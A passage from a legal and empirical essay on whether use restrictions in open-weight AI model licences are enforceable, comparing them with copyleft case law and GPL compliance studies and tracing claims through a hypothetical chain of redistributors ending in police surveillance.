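However, wording alone cannot make breaking a licence term copyright infringement. The terms of Blizzard Entertainment's online game World of Warcraft forbid bots, programs that play on a person's behalf. MDY Industries sold a bot called Glider. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider lost their permission to run the game, so they made an infringing copy each time the game loaded into a computer's memory. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected this argument. It held that breaking a licence term is copyright infringement only if the term has a link, or nexus, to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying,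 adapting or distributing. Using a bot broke a promise to Blizzard but did not infringe any of those rights. The judges reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

The flow-down clause probably passes this test because it governs distribution, one of the exclusive rights. The ban on surveillance probably fails it, because a police force that tracks people with a model copies it only by loading the weights into memory, and Blizzard lost on that point. A developer could try to avoid *MDY* by permitting people to copy the model only for purposes other than surveillance. Licences that forbid commercial use often work this way, and Henderson and Lemley accept that a software developer can usually enforce a non-commercial limit through copyright. But a judge might still see a surveillance limit worded this way as a ban on conduct.

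### Whether a later recipient agreed to anything

Without copyright, the developer needs a contract. According to Henderson and Lemley, most American courts require only reasonable notice and a conspicuous link to the terms to form a contract with a website user. Meta and Stability AI went further and made people click to accept the terms before downloading from their official pages. Someone who obtained a model there has probably made a contract.

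Users often re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a third-party website that offered Stable Diffusion without showing any terms. Someone who gets a model this way has promised the developer nothing. With GPL software, that person would still need the copyright holder's permission to distribute it, but nobody needs permission to distribute model weights if copyright doesn't protect them.

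American courts have occasionally enforced restrictions against later owners of a product, but they are generally reluctant to do so. Henderson and Lemley note that in those cases the terms were attached to a particular object or piece of software and were passed on with it. When someone replaces a model's licence with the word "MIT", later users receive the model with no restrictions attached.

Some developers weaken their own use restrictions by the way they release a model. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and publishes a separate usage policy that the model pages don't mention. Chae and colleagues note that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, does not require acceptance, and already contains a full list of conditions for redistribution. The usage policy therefore conflicts with the licence, which probably takes precedence. American courts are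 also sceptical of linked terms that a user had no reason to notice.

### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

Vizio argued that federal copyright law preempted a television buyer's claim to source code. An AI company's opponent can make the same argument even if the model has no copyright, because many courts apply preemption to any material of a kind that copyright covers, even if the particular material is unprotected. They reason that Congress left facts, ideas and methods free for everyone to copy, and that a private contract should not remove that freedom.

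Courts disagree over how far use restrictions reach. ProCD sold a telephone directory on CD-ROM, with a licence in the box that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit in Chicago enforced the licence even though the listings were probably free to copy. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, unlike copyright, which binds everyone. The case is therefore good authority for a developer enforcing a restriction against someone who agreed to a contract, but not against anyone else.

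The Second Circuit in New York has been less receptive to such contract claims. Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, did not own the copyright in the songs, but it accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. In 2022 the court held that the contract claim was an attempt to control copying and that copyright law preempted it.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling its users' public posts. X did not own the posts, but its terms forbade collecting them. William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, held that X was trying to build a private copyright system by imposing terms on hundreds of millions of people, which would interfere with the balance Congress had struck. He distinguished this from a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties, and from state privacy laws,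 which have purposes outside copyright.

A ban on surveillance has a reasonable chance under all these decisions, because it aims to protect people's privacy rather than to control copying. Henderson and Lemley think courts may treat many bans on harmful use this way, although they expect Alsup's reasoning to create problems even for those. The flow-down clause is more open to challenge, since it sets the terms on which people may distribute the model. A developer could answer that a promise to bind the next recipient is an extra duty that copyright does not impose, as the federal judge in the Vizio case said of the promise to supply source code.

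The flow-down clause is therefore easier to enforce through copyright, while the surveillance ban is easier to enforce through contract. A developer whose model has no copyright needs the flow-down clause to create contracts with later recipients, but that clause is more vulnerable than the surveillance ban when the only claim is for breach of contract.

### First sale

Someone who owns a lawfully made copy of a book can resell it without asking the publisher. Lawyers call this first sale, or exhaustion, because the first sale uses up the publisher's control over that copy. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court applied a similar rule to patents. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to have them refilled. The court held that Lexmark could not use its patents against a company that refilled the cartridges, though it might still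 sue those customers for breaking their promise.

First sale does not help someone who uploads a model or installs it in a line of products, because the rule covers the resale of existing copies and these people make new ones. It could help the final buyer. American law lets the owner of a copy of a computer program load it into memory to run it, so a police force that owned lawful copies of a model might not need the developer's permission to run them.

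But the buyer may not count as an owner. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a software customer has only a licence if the publisher calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use. Open-weight licences limit use but generally let anyone pass the model on, so they meet only part of the test.

### Where European law may differ

European copyright law also requires human creativity, and one study that Henderson and Lemley cite raises similar doubts about whether it protects models. The European Union has a separate right, which the United States lacks, that protects databases made with substantial investment even if they are not creative. This right is more likely to protect a training dataset than a model, because a database must consist of independent items that people can consult individually, and a single weight means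 nothing by itself.

European contract law may be more favorable to developers. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison website had taken flight data from Ryanair's site after ticking a box to accept its terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protected the data, the database directive did not prevent Ryanair from restricting its use by contract. In the Second Circuit, a company without copyright can lose its contract claim too. National rules on unfair terms still apply in Europe, and the decision does not help developers against someone who never accepted any terms.

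EU law also draws the line between infringement and breach of contract differently. In *IT Development v. Free Mobile* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a customer who modified software in breach of its licence could face the remedies for infringement, even though the parties had a contract. France's highest court later took the same view in the dispute between Entr'Ouvert and Orange. Unlike changing a program's code, however, watching people in the street is not an act that copyright reserves to the author.

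European courts have also limited software makers' control over resold copies. Microsoft once supplied cheaper copies of its programs for sale only with new computers. In 2000 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Microsoft could not stop a dealer from selling them separately, because it had already allowed the copies onto the market. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice extended this rule, known as exhaustion, to downloaded software that a customer had paid to use indefinitely. Most open-weight models are free, so it is unclear whether downloading one counts as a sale.

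### What supporters of use restrictions can reply

Henderson and Lemley's argument is weakest when the developer knows the integrator. A company that signs an agreement with the developer, or clicks to accept one in its own name, cannot claim it never agreed. Henderson and Lemley concede that some terms may then be enforceable, especially where courts follow *ProCD*. A signed agreement between two companies also resembles the negotiated contracts that Alsup set apart. A developer could therefore ask large commercial users to identify themselves and sign an agreement, and let everyone else download under the public licence.

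Even if the developer had a contract claim, Henderson and Lemley expect that damages would be hard to calculate. X ran into this problem when it sued two nonprofits that scraped posts to study hate speech. One appeal judge questioned its claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The developer could also seek an injunction or write a fixed sum for each breach into the agreement, although courts can refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

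The researchers behind the RAIL licences also argue that a licence can deter misuse even if nobody sues, because a company's lawyers may reject a model whose terms forbid what the company plans to do. Uncertainty over enforcement could help, since a cautious firm may not want to be the test case. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can be useful to companies without being enforceable.

Deterrence works best on firms that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it can also discourage useful work. Henderson and Lemley describe how the image generator company Midjourney threatened in its terms to recover money from users who infringed other people's copyright. Midjourney dropped the threat after researchers who were testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures complained. If a term worries honest researchers but a firm with bad intentions ignores it, the term may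 do more harm than good.

### Courts and non-commercial licences

Of the licences that have been tested, the most similar to an AI use restriction is the non-commercial licence from Creative Commons, an organisation that publishes standard licences for texts, pictures and music. It lets anyone copy a work for purposes not primarily aimed at commercial advantage or payment. Like a ban on using AI for surveillance, it permits or forbids the same act depending on its purpose.

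Great Minds, a non-profit publisher, released its mathematics teaching materials under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. School districts paid FedEx Office to photocopy them, and Great Minds sued FedEx Office for infringement, arguing that the copy shop was making copies for profit. In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled for FedEx Office because the schools were using the materials non-commercially and the licence did not stop them from hiring someone to do the copying. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Great Minds v. Office Depot* (2019), although Great Minds alleged that Office Depot had sought the schools' business.

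Great Minds lost twice, even though it clearly held a copyright and its restriction was directly tied to copying. The judges would not extend the restriction to a situation the licence did not mention. They also looked at the customer's purpose rather than the supplier's. A cloud company that runs a restricted model for a law-abiding customer could use the same argument, but a company that supplies a police force with tracking cameras could not, because its customer's purpose is the one the licence forbids.

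In Germany, a photographer sued Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster, for using a picture on its website that he had released under a non-commercial licence. In 2014 the Cologne Higher Regional Court found the meaning of "non-commercial" too unclear to rule out use by a public broadcaster. The photographer won only because Deutschlandradio had cropped out his name. Many AI restrictions are at least as vague, and judges are likely to resolve doubts against a developer that wrote the terms itself.

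### Recipients who remove restrictions

A clause in version 3 of the GPL and the AGPL lets recipients delete a "further restriction" if the program comes with a notice that it is under the licence together with that restriction. Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) explains the problem the clause was meant to solve. A company would publish a program with the text of GPL version 2 and add a second file forbidding commercial redistribution. Users who thought they had free software had to obey the strictest reading of the two documents.

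*Neo4j v. PureThink* tested the clause. Neo4j makes a database and had offered its enterprise version under the AGPL. In May 2018 it added the Commons Clause, which barred people who had not paid from reselling the software or selling certain support services. John Mark Suhy, founder of the consulting firm PureThink, promoted a version without the Commons Clause and described it as free and open source. Neo4j sued in California, partly for false advertising.

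According to the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, the trial judge held in 2021 that the clause let recipients remove only restrictions added by someone further down the chain, not those added by the original licensor. The judge therefore found Suhy's advertising false. The Ninth Circuit agreed in a short decision that does not count as precedent.

The Software Freedom Conservancy thinks this reading is wrong and dangerous to copyleft. It objected that the order against Suhy was only preliminary. In a brief for a later appeal, it argued that Neo4j had chosen to use the AGPL's text, including the removal clause, and that the court should not rescue Neo4j from a poor choice. That appeal was pending in January 2025, when the Conservancy announced the brief in *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025).

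The same clause was disputed again in 2026, in a case involving the office programs OnlyOffice and Nextcloud. OnlyOffice's source files license the program under the AGPL, but they also require distributors to keep the OnlyOffice logo and give them no rights to its trademarks. The Software Freedom Conservancy uses the term "badgeware" for programs with advertising that users may not remove, and argues that this same AGPL clause lets users resist it.

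An AI developer that released a model under the AGPL with an added ban on surveillance would invite recipients to delete the ban, and could defend it only with a disputed ruling. BigScience avoided this problem by writing a licence with no removal clause. *Neo4j* also suggests another way to sue a company that relabels a restricted model. Neo4j won its early ruling against Suhy by challenging his public statements about the software, without first having to prove copyright infringement.

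### Stripped licence terms after *Doe v. GitHub*

Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, forbids removing "copyright management information" from a work. This includes the author's name, the copyright notice and, as *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) explains, the work's licence or terms of use. Someone who deletes a model's use restrictions before republishing it might therefore break this law. The statute allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, which would help a developer that gave its model away.

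On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed the law's use against AI companies in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). Programmers had published code on GitHub, a website owned by Microsoft, under licences, most of which required users to keep the author's name and the licence. GitHub and OpenAI trained the coding assistants Copilot and Codex on that code. The programmers complained that the assistants sometimes reproduced it almost word for word without the name or licence.

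The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury but dismissed the claim. They held that Copilot creates a new work that never had the notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy. The programmers also wanted to argue that the companies had removed notices while preparing the training data, but the Ninth Circuit refused to consider this because the programmers had not raised it properly in time.

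Under the ruling, a claim is still possible against someone who downloads a restricted model, deletes the licence and uploads the same file. That person has removed terms from an existing copy, which the judges said Copilot had not done. A fine-tuned model is harder to classify, because most of its structure comes from the original but many of its weights have changed. Distillation would probably be treated as Copilot was, because a model trained on another model's answers has new weights that never carried the original terms.

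Section 1202, however, protects only information attached to copyrighted works, so it does not cover a model without copyright. Liability also requires that the person who removed the terms had reason to know that doing so would help or hide infringement. If a court treats the surveillance ban as a covenant, using the model for surveillance is not infringement, and the developer would have to point to unlicensed copying instead.

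*Doe v. GitHub* may yet produce a more useful ruling. The programmers' two claims for breach of contract are still pending in the trial court, and Knowing Machines reports that they include breach of the open-source licences. A decision on them could show whether a licence posted with a file binds a company that collects the file automatically, along with millions of others.

### What A could claim against B, C and D

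In a hypothetical case, developer A releases a model under a licence that bans its use for surveillance. B fine-tunes the model and relabels it as MIT-licensed. C builds B's version into cameras, and police force D uses the cameras to follow people. The table lists the claims A might bring under American law.

| Defendant | Claim | What helps A | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Copyright infringement | The flow-down clause limits distribution, so it is probably a condition | The weights may have no copyright |
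| B | Breach of contract | B may have clicked to accept the licence | B may have got the model elsewhere; preemption; A's loss is hard to price |
| B | Removing licence terms (section 1202) | B took the terms off an existing model | Needs copyright, and reason to know that removal would help infringement; fine-tuning may have made a new work |
| B | False advertising | The label "MIT" contradicts A's licence | B may not be advertising commercially, or A may have lost no business |
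| C | Copyright infringement | B could not give C permission to copy A's work | The weights may have no copyright |
| C | Breach of contract | Nothing, unless C also dealt with A | C never agreed to A's terms |
| C | Interference with B's contract | A can tell C about the contract | C did not know of it when B broke it |
| C | Contributing to infringement by D | C built the cameras to track people | C believed the model was free to use; surveillance is probably not infringement |
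| D | Copyright infringement | D's cameras copy the model into memory | *MDY*; first sale, if the copies were lawful; no copyright in the weights |
| D | Breach of contract | Nothing | D never agreed to A's terms |

Most of the claims A could bring against anyone beyond B depend on copyright in the weights. If A has that copyright, C infringed it by copying the model into its cameras without permission. C's honest belief in B's label may reduce the damages but does not excuse the infringement. A could ask a court to stop the sales without proving anything about surveillance, because the missing terms would be enough.

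A would be worse off if B and C had obeyed the flow-down clause. C would then have a licence to copy the model, and A would have to rely on the surveillance ban, which a court following *MDY* would probably treat as a covenant. If passing on the terms created a contract between A and C, C might have promised A to obey the ban. But D would have made its promise to C, and C has little reason to sue its customer for using the cameras as intended.

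A also has little chance of holding B or C liable for what D does. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider is not liable for its users' copyright infringement without intent to contribute to it. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) describes the standard as "conscious, culpable conduct". C meant D to track people, which is different from meaning D to infringe A's copyright.

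The interference claim would be stronger against a company that knew about the contract, so A could write to C to tell it what B had promised. C could still reply that B broke the contract on its own before C got involved. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not preempt Blizzard's claim that MDY had encouraged players to break their contracts, and sent the claim back for trial. In the GitHub case, the trial judge dismissed the programmers' interference claim.

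D might have a further defence because it is a public body. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the Supreme Court held that American states are immune from damages claims for copyright infringement. That immunity covers a state's police force but not a city's.

If the weights have no copyright, A probably has no claim against C or D. A can sue B for breach of contract if B accepted the terms, and perhaps for false advertising, although it is harder to call the "MIT" label misleading if anyone was free to copy the model. To bind C, A would have to learn that C was using the model and persuade it to sign an agreement. C has no need to sign when B's version is free to download.

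## How often copyleft is obeyed

Copyleft disputes seldom end in a judgment, so programmers rely mainly on companies to comply without one. Premise 2 is that most companies do, either unprompted or once challenged. There is no reliable figure for the share of all distributors who comply. Enforcers have watched the consumer electronics industry most closely, and violations there are easy to find and some last for years. Companies comply more often once challenged, but enforcers reach only some of the violators and report growing resistance.

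People often confuse four measures of compliance:

- the share of all distributors who comply;
- the share of audited products that contain a licence conflict;
- the quality of the source code that companies release on request;
- the share of challenged violators who end up complying.

### The share of all distributors who comply

To calculate this share, a researcher would need a list of every company that ships copyleft code. No such list exists, because companies don't register their use of the GPL and some don't know they are using it. Checking each company would also be slow, because the GPL allows a written offer in place of the source. A researcher who finds no source on a company's website still has to ask for it, wait, and try to build whatever the company sends.

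Large scans use a simpler test, in which a program searches finished products for text and function names that match known copyleft code, and researchers then look for published source. In *Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale*, Duan, Bijlani and colleagues scanned 1.6 million free Android apps collected in December 2016. Their tool, OSSPolice, found GPL or AGPL code in about 40,000 apps. It found clear signs that 55 of these were open source and flagged most of the others as potential violators.

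Most of the 1.6 million apps had no copyleft duty to break, so dividing 40,000 by that total, which gives 2.5%, does not yield a violation rate. Some apps with copyleft code were also covered by commercial licences, so we can't conclude that nearly all of them were in breach. The tool found MuPDF, a document viewer, in 34,055 apps. Artifex, the company that sued Hancom, owns MuPDF and also offers it under a commercial licence. When the researchers sent Artifex their list, it removed its own customers and warned that Adobe's licensees could also use MuPDF lawfully.

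Duan and colleagues also emailed ten developers of flagged apps asking for their source code, and none had supplied it when the paper went to press. One developer had advertised an app as GPL software but refused to release its code, and pointed the researchers to another app that was supposedly "99%" similar. Ten developers are too few to estimate a compliance rate, but asking for the source is a more direct test of compliance than looking for it online.

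*One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) applied a similar method to firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras. Among 34,136 firmware files, the researchers flagged 2,478 commercial ones from ten manufacturers as potential GPL or AGPL violations. That count probably includes some files whose source was available, because 1,769 of the flagged files came from four manufacturers that ran websites for source code. Even on those websites, the researchers could not find the source for some products. They asked nine of the ten manufacturers for missing source, and none replied.

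Both scans counted products rather than companies, and one manufacturer, TP-Link, accounts for 847 of the flagged firmware files. An older scan by the software company OpenLogic found a compliance rate of 29%, but according to Linux Pro Magazine's *OpenLogic Research Finds Mobile Apps Fail to Comply with OSS Licenses*, it covered only 68 relevant apps. Of these, 52 used the permissive Apache licence and 16 used the GPL or LGPL.

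The Software Freedom Conservancy makes the broadest claim. After reviewing the use of Linux in consumer devices around 2020, it concluded in *The Strategic GPL Enforcement Initiative* that most major manufacturers were failing to comply, but it gave no sample or method. The Conservancy hears mainly about products that people complain about, and it was making the case for new lawsuits. Still, few organisations have examined as many source releases. Bradley Kuhn, one of its leaders, had made a similar point in *12 Years of GPL Compliance* (Kuhn, 2011), offering to bet almost any amount that an hour online would turn up a GPL-violating device he had never seen before. His offer suggests that violations were numerous, but it doesn't show what share of devices violated the GPL.

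### Licence conflicts in audited code

A product has a licence conflict when it contains code whose terms it cannot meet in its current form, such as GPL code in a program that the owner wants to keep closed. The best-known figures come from Black Duck, a company that audits software and sells tools for managing open-source code. According to Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report*, 68% of the codebases in its latest audits had licence conflicts, up from 56% a year earlier. Synopsys, which previously published the series, reported 53% for audits in 2023.

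The 947 codebases in Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026) are not a random sample. Clients submitted them between November 2024 and October 2025 for mergers, regulatory compliance or internal risk checks. Some clients may have ordered an audit because they suspected a problem, which would raise the rate, while others may take more care over licences than companies that never pay for an audit, which would lower it.

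A license conflict is also different from a violation. A company that uses GPL code only on its own computers doesn't have to give anyone the source, and a company that learns of a conflict before a product launch can still fix it. A television maker can break the GPL without any conflict between its components' licenses if it leaves out the source code for Linux.

The figure also depends on what the auditor counts. Black Duck's *2025 Open Source Risk in M&A by the Numbers* reports conflicts in 85% of the mergers and acquisitions Black Duck audited. A deal can involve several codebases, and a conflict in any one of them is presumably enough for the deal to count.

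For the same reason, the rate tends to rise as codebases grow. The average application in Black Duck's audits went from 911 open-source components to 1,180 in a year. Suppose every component has the same small, independent chance of causing a conflict. If 56% of codebases with 911 components have at least one conflict, the expected share with 1,180 components is 1 − 0.44^(1,180/911), or about 65%. Real components are not independent and codebases vary widely in size, but growth alone could explain much of the rise from 56% to 68%. Black Duck also attributes the increase largely to the growing number of third-party components.

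Studies of public code avoid the bias of paying clients but have other problems. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, traced identical files across public software projects. They found 212 million pairs of projects that shared at least ten files, and rated 39% of them as high-risk for licence noncompliance. Where a project had several licences, they assumed the least risky combination. Assuming the riskiest raised the figure to 51%.

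Little of this risk involves copyleft. In about 35 million of the 82 million high-risk pairs, neither project had a licence, and copyright law forbids most copying without one. Judging by the sample the researchers studied more closely, copyleft code accounted for at most about a tenth of the high-risk pairs. The 39% therefore mostly reflects programmers who never chose a licence.

Even the share of projects without a licence depends on which projects researchers sample. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026) puts it at 83%, well above earlier estimates, which came mainly from mature projects. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on licence management, mentions a study in which 24% of JavaScript projects with more than one licence had introduced at least one incompatibility. Figures of 24%, 39%, 68% and 85% can all be accurate because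 each describes a different group.

### The quality of released source code

A company may send source code that is useless to the person who asked for it. In a 2014 talk, Kuhn described how the Conservancy checks what it receives, as Edge (2014) reported in *Collaborative GPL enforcement*:

1. Staff confirm the violation and send the company a formal demand to stop infringing.
2. They ask for the complete corresponding source.
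3. They try to compile it and install the result on the device.
4. If this fails, they report what is wrong, sometimes enclosing a correction, and ask again.
5. Once the source works, they ask the company to tell its customers and to pay for the staff's time. They then restore its permission to distribute the software.

A company's first source release almost never passed review. The median case took five to seven rounds, and the longest took 23. *Dealing with Incomplete Copyleft Source That Doesn't Correspond* (Kühn, formerly spelled Kuhn, 2026) gives an average of about fifteen by May 2026. A few very long cases can raise an average without changing the median, so the figures do not prove that reviews now take more than twice as many rounds. They cover only companies that someone had reported, which probably release worse source than companies nobody reports.

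Kuhn's test for an adequate release was fairly lenient. He judged a build step inadequate if it held up a reasonably talented engineer for more than an hour or two. The Conservancy had accepted untidy written instructions, including some that required a version of Red Hat Linux from 2000. But its staff also expected to be able to install the compiled software on the device. Some releases that the Conservancy would reject may therefore satisfy version 2 of the GPL as the judge in the Vizio case read it.

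*Copyleft compliance misconception #2* (Gingerich, 2018), by the Conservancy's compliance engineer, describes why so many attempts at compliance fail. Even when companies had a full list of faults and a correction for each, they very rarely fixed everything on the first attempt. They often made one or two of the corrections and ignored the others. Sometimes a correction exposed a new fault, such as when a company named the compiler it had used and the engineer found that the code did not compile with it. More rarely, a company refused to release part of the code because it thought the GPL did not apply to that part. Gingerich found that few violators fixed everything within the 30 days that version 3 of the GPL and several corporate pledges allow.

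Software Freedom Conservancy's *Use The Source*, a public collection of 21 source releases, includes some of these exchanges. Cisco supplied source for a network switch in May 2023. By its fourth attempt, in January 2025, it had updated only part of the Linux kernel and had sent no corrections for the rest. The router maker AVM sent its third version after Sebastian Steck sued it.

Other releases in the collection comply. *A build system aimed at license compliance* (Edge, 2026) describes working instructions from Samsung, AVM and the small router company ThinkPenguin. ThinkPenguin ships a CD with its router, and the buyer runs essentially one command and uploads the result through the router's web page. These examples show that both large and small manufacturers can comply. The collection cannot provide a compliance rate, because volunteers choose which products to submit and it includes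 a router that the Conservancy helped develop.

The typical complaint has also changed. In 2014, buyers usually reported a device that came with no offer of source, or an offer that produced nothing. Kühn wrote in 2026 that incomplete source had become the most common violation, and that nearly all violations were now deliberate. Some companies, for example, publish the original program without their own changes, or publish build scripts they never used themselves. But enforcers can only infer motives from conduct, and several of the faults Gingerich listed could come from poor engineering. Careful companies may also have stopped making simple mistakes, leaving enforcers with a larger share of stubborn cases.

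### What violators do once challenged

Enforcers' early results were good. Around 2000, several companies put GNU tar, a program for bundling files, into closed-source backup products. According to Kuhn, all but one complied when challenged, and the other replaced tar with its own program. The Software Freedom Conservancy also reports achieving compliance in all fourteen BusyBox cases it began in 2009.

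These counts depend on what compliance means. The fourteen include Westinghouse, which lost by default. The Conservancy says that VMware eventually complied, but it did so by removing Linux, and only when its product was near the end of its life. Removal ends the infringement without giving users the source code, though removing an AI model would satisfy a developer that wanted to stop its use for surveillance.

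Even the most celebrated success in enforcing copyleft was incomplete. In 2003 buyers discovered Linux and BusyBox in the Linksys WRT54G, a home router sold without source code. A coalition led by the Free Software Foundation got source code released by early 2004, and volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, replacement software that now runs on many makes of router. But the release left out the wireless driver, and Kühn says the volunteers had to reconstruct the build and installation system. The release also didn't keep Linksys products in compliance, as the foundation's 2008 lawsuit against Cisco showed.

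Enforcers could not challenge most reported violations right away. According to Kuhn's slides, the Conservancy had more than 100 violations in its queue from 2007 onwards and more than 300 by July 2011, and the Free Software Foundation's queue was just as long. In May 2014 the Conservancy's queue still had over 300, with new reports arriving at least weekly. The length of a queue does not measure the compliance rate, because it depends on how many people complain and how many staff are available. It does show that the enforcers' successes came from the minority of reported violations they had time to pursue. The Conservancy gives priority to the kinds of device where a success would help the most users, so its cases are not typical of all violations.

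Challenges also seem to have become less effective. The Software Freedom Conservancy recalls that companies once complied after some education and help with their suppliers. After the BusyBox lawsuits, it noticed companies slowly moving towards deliberate violation, stalling and in effect daring it to sue. Vizio, which first drew complaints in 2012, was still contesting its duties in court in 2026. The Conservancy has not published how many companies it challenged each year and how many complied, so nobody can calculate how far the success rate has fallen.

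### How high success can coexist with low compliance

Suppose 1,000 companies in an industry ship GPL software. Enforcers have time to challenge 40 violators, and 36 comply. The enforcers can truthfully report a 90% success rate. The table applies that result to two invented industries.

| | Careless industry | Careful industry |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that comply unprompted | 300 | 900 |
| Violators | 700 | 100 |
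| Violators challenged | 40 | 40 |
| Violators that comply after a challenge | 36 | 36 |
| Success rate among challenged violators | 90% | 90% |
| Overall compliance | 33.6% | 93.6% |

Overall compliance equals c + (1 − c) × q × s, where c is the share of companies that comply unprompted, q is the share of violators that enforcers challenge, and s is the share of challenged violators that then comply. For the careless industry, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × (40/700) × 0.9 = 0.336. Raising its overall compliance to 80% would take about 556 challenges instead of 40. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which of the two industries the enforcers are working in.

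This calculation leaves out deterrence. If each of the 36 successes frightened five other violators into complying, that would add 180 compliant companies and raise overall compliance in the careless industry to 51.6%. Kuhn has argued that some financial penalty is necessary because companies would otherwise wait for a complaint before complying. Nobody has measured how many companies comply because they saw someone else get caught.

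### How violations start with suppliers

A brand often breaks the GPL with software that it neither wrote nor chose. It buys a chip or a nearly finished device from a supplier, with compiled software based on Linux. According to Gingerich, suppliers often know they are violating the GPL but do not tell their customers that the software contains Linux or that the source is incomplete. Rebuilding the main software from source would reveal that some of it is missing, but most brands never do this. They add their own application and rush the product to market.

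The problem emerges when a buyer asks the brand for source code it has never had. By then the brand has signed its contracts and may need the same supplier for its next product, so it has little bargaining power. It forwards one incomplete release after another from the supplier to the Conservancy. OSADL's *How to comply with Open Source licenses?*, a guide from an industry association, warns that a company that simply passes on a supplier's compiled code may have to bear all the legal risk.

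The Linksys case followed this pattern. Cisco had bought Linksys only weeks before the coalition contacted it, and the breach had begun two companies up the supply chain with Broadcom, the chip supplier from which the missing wireless driver came.

Kuhn recalled manufacturers who insisted that they made only hardware. When he pointed to the software on their websites, they said it came from somebody else. He asked violators to state on the record that their supplier had broken the licence, so that he could pursue the supplier instead, but none would. According to Edge, they all asked him not to contact their suppliers. Enforcers therefore had to deal with one brand at a time, even when several brands might have bought the same non-compliant software.

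Camera maker C in the surveillance example is in a similar position, because it relied on B's false "MIT" label. But C could correct its own breach of the flow-down clause by copying the missing restrictions from A's website, whereas a brand correcting a breach of the GPL needs source code that only its supplier may have. Low compliance with the duty to supply source code is therefore weak evidence that companies would refuse to pass on a page of terms.

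### What compliance programmes, indemnities and inventories have changed

Companies have more help with compliance than they did in 2003. The OpenChain Project, an industry effort under the Linux Foundation, publishes a specification of recommended processes for managing open-source software (OpenChain Project, *Bonjour! The OpenChain Specification Is In French*, 2017). The number of companies that adopt the specification would not measure compliance, because a company can follow a good process and still ship an incomplete source archive. The Software Freedom Conservancy says that, in its experience, most companies lack procedures that reliably produce compliant source. It recommends that they set up response teams for licence complaints, like those many companies have for security incidents.

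Demand for outside checks has been weak. The Free Software Foundation once hoped to fund its enforcement by certifying that products complied. Kuhn estimated that it would have to charge at least $10,000 per release to break even, and nobody was willing to pay. He thought companies that knew enough to want the service expected to get away with violations.

An indemnity is a supplier's promise to cover a customer's losses if the product infringes. Verizon obtained one from a supplier that had also promised to use no open-source software. When the supplier's device turned out to contain Linux and BusyBox, the indemnity kept Verizon from becoming the target of enforcement, according to Edge. Such a clause gives the supplier a financial reason to check its code, but it does not by itself give the customer any source code.

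Being caught can change a company's habits. The Conservancy once sued Samsung over the software in a television. When a problem later arose with Samsung's code for reading memory cards and drives, the company worked with the Conservancy and fixed it within weeks, whereas most violations took months or years to fix.

A software inventory lists the components in a product, usually with their versions and licences. Many tools build it from the packages that programmers declare, so they miss code that someone has copied in. Black Duck found 84% of open-source components automatically from such declarations and needed deeper analysis for the other 16%. Jahanshahi and colleagues checked a sample of 57,341 high-risk pairs of projects that shared copied files, and only 2.43% had a declared dependency that would have revealed the connection. The results differ partly because Black Duck counted all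 the components in commercial products, while Jahanshahi and colleagues looked only at projects they already knew had files in common.

An inventory also does not include the source code of the components it lists. The build system for the OpenWrt One, the Conservancy's router, assembles the source release as part of making the product. A developer chooses the components from a menu, and the system saves the choices and downloads the source of each one. The developer then adds 24 lines of instructions for building and installing the software. The finished archive is 1.2 gigabytes, while other companies have sent the Conservancy archives of up to 20 gigabytes, padded with irrelevant files.

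Security law may do more than copyleft to make companies keep inventories of their software components. Edge reports that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to know whether their devices have security vulnerabilities, which a full list of components helps them find out. Companies still give licences less attention than security. In a Black Duck survey reported by Digital IT News, 76% of organisations checked AI-generated code for security risks, but only 54% checked it for intellectual-property and licence risks.

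No study has compared companies before and after they adopted these tools, so the tools' effect on compliance is unknown. The tools also depend on accurate labels. If an inventory of C's cameras relied on the licence B gave, it would list the model as MIT-licensed, and C would have no reason to look further.

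## How often AI licence terms survive redistribution

Camera maker C relied on the label that B gave the model, so it matters how often people keep the original label. Researchers can measure this because many open-weight models and the applications that use them are public. They found that the licence labels of use-restricted models almost never reappear on applications that use those models. This does not by itself show that licences were broken, since an application can use a model without passing on a copy.

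### How many models carry use restrictions

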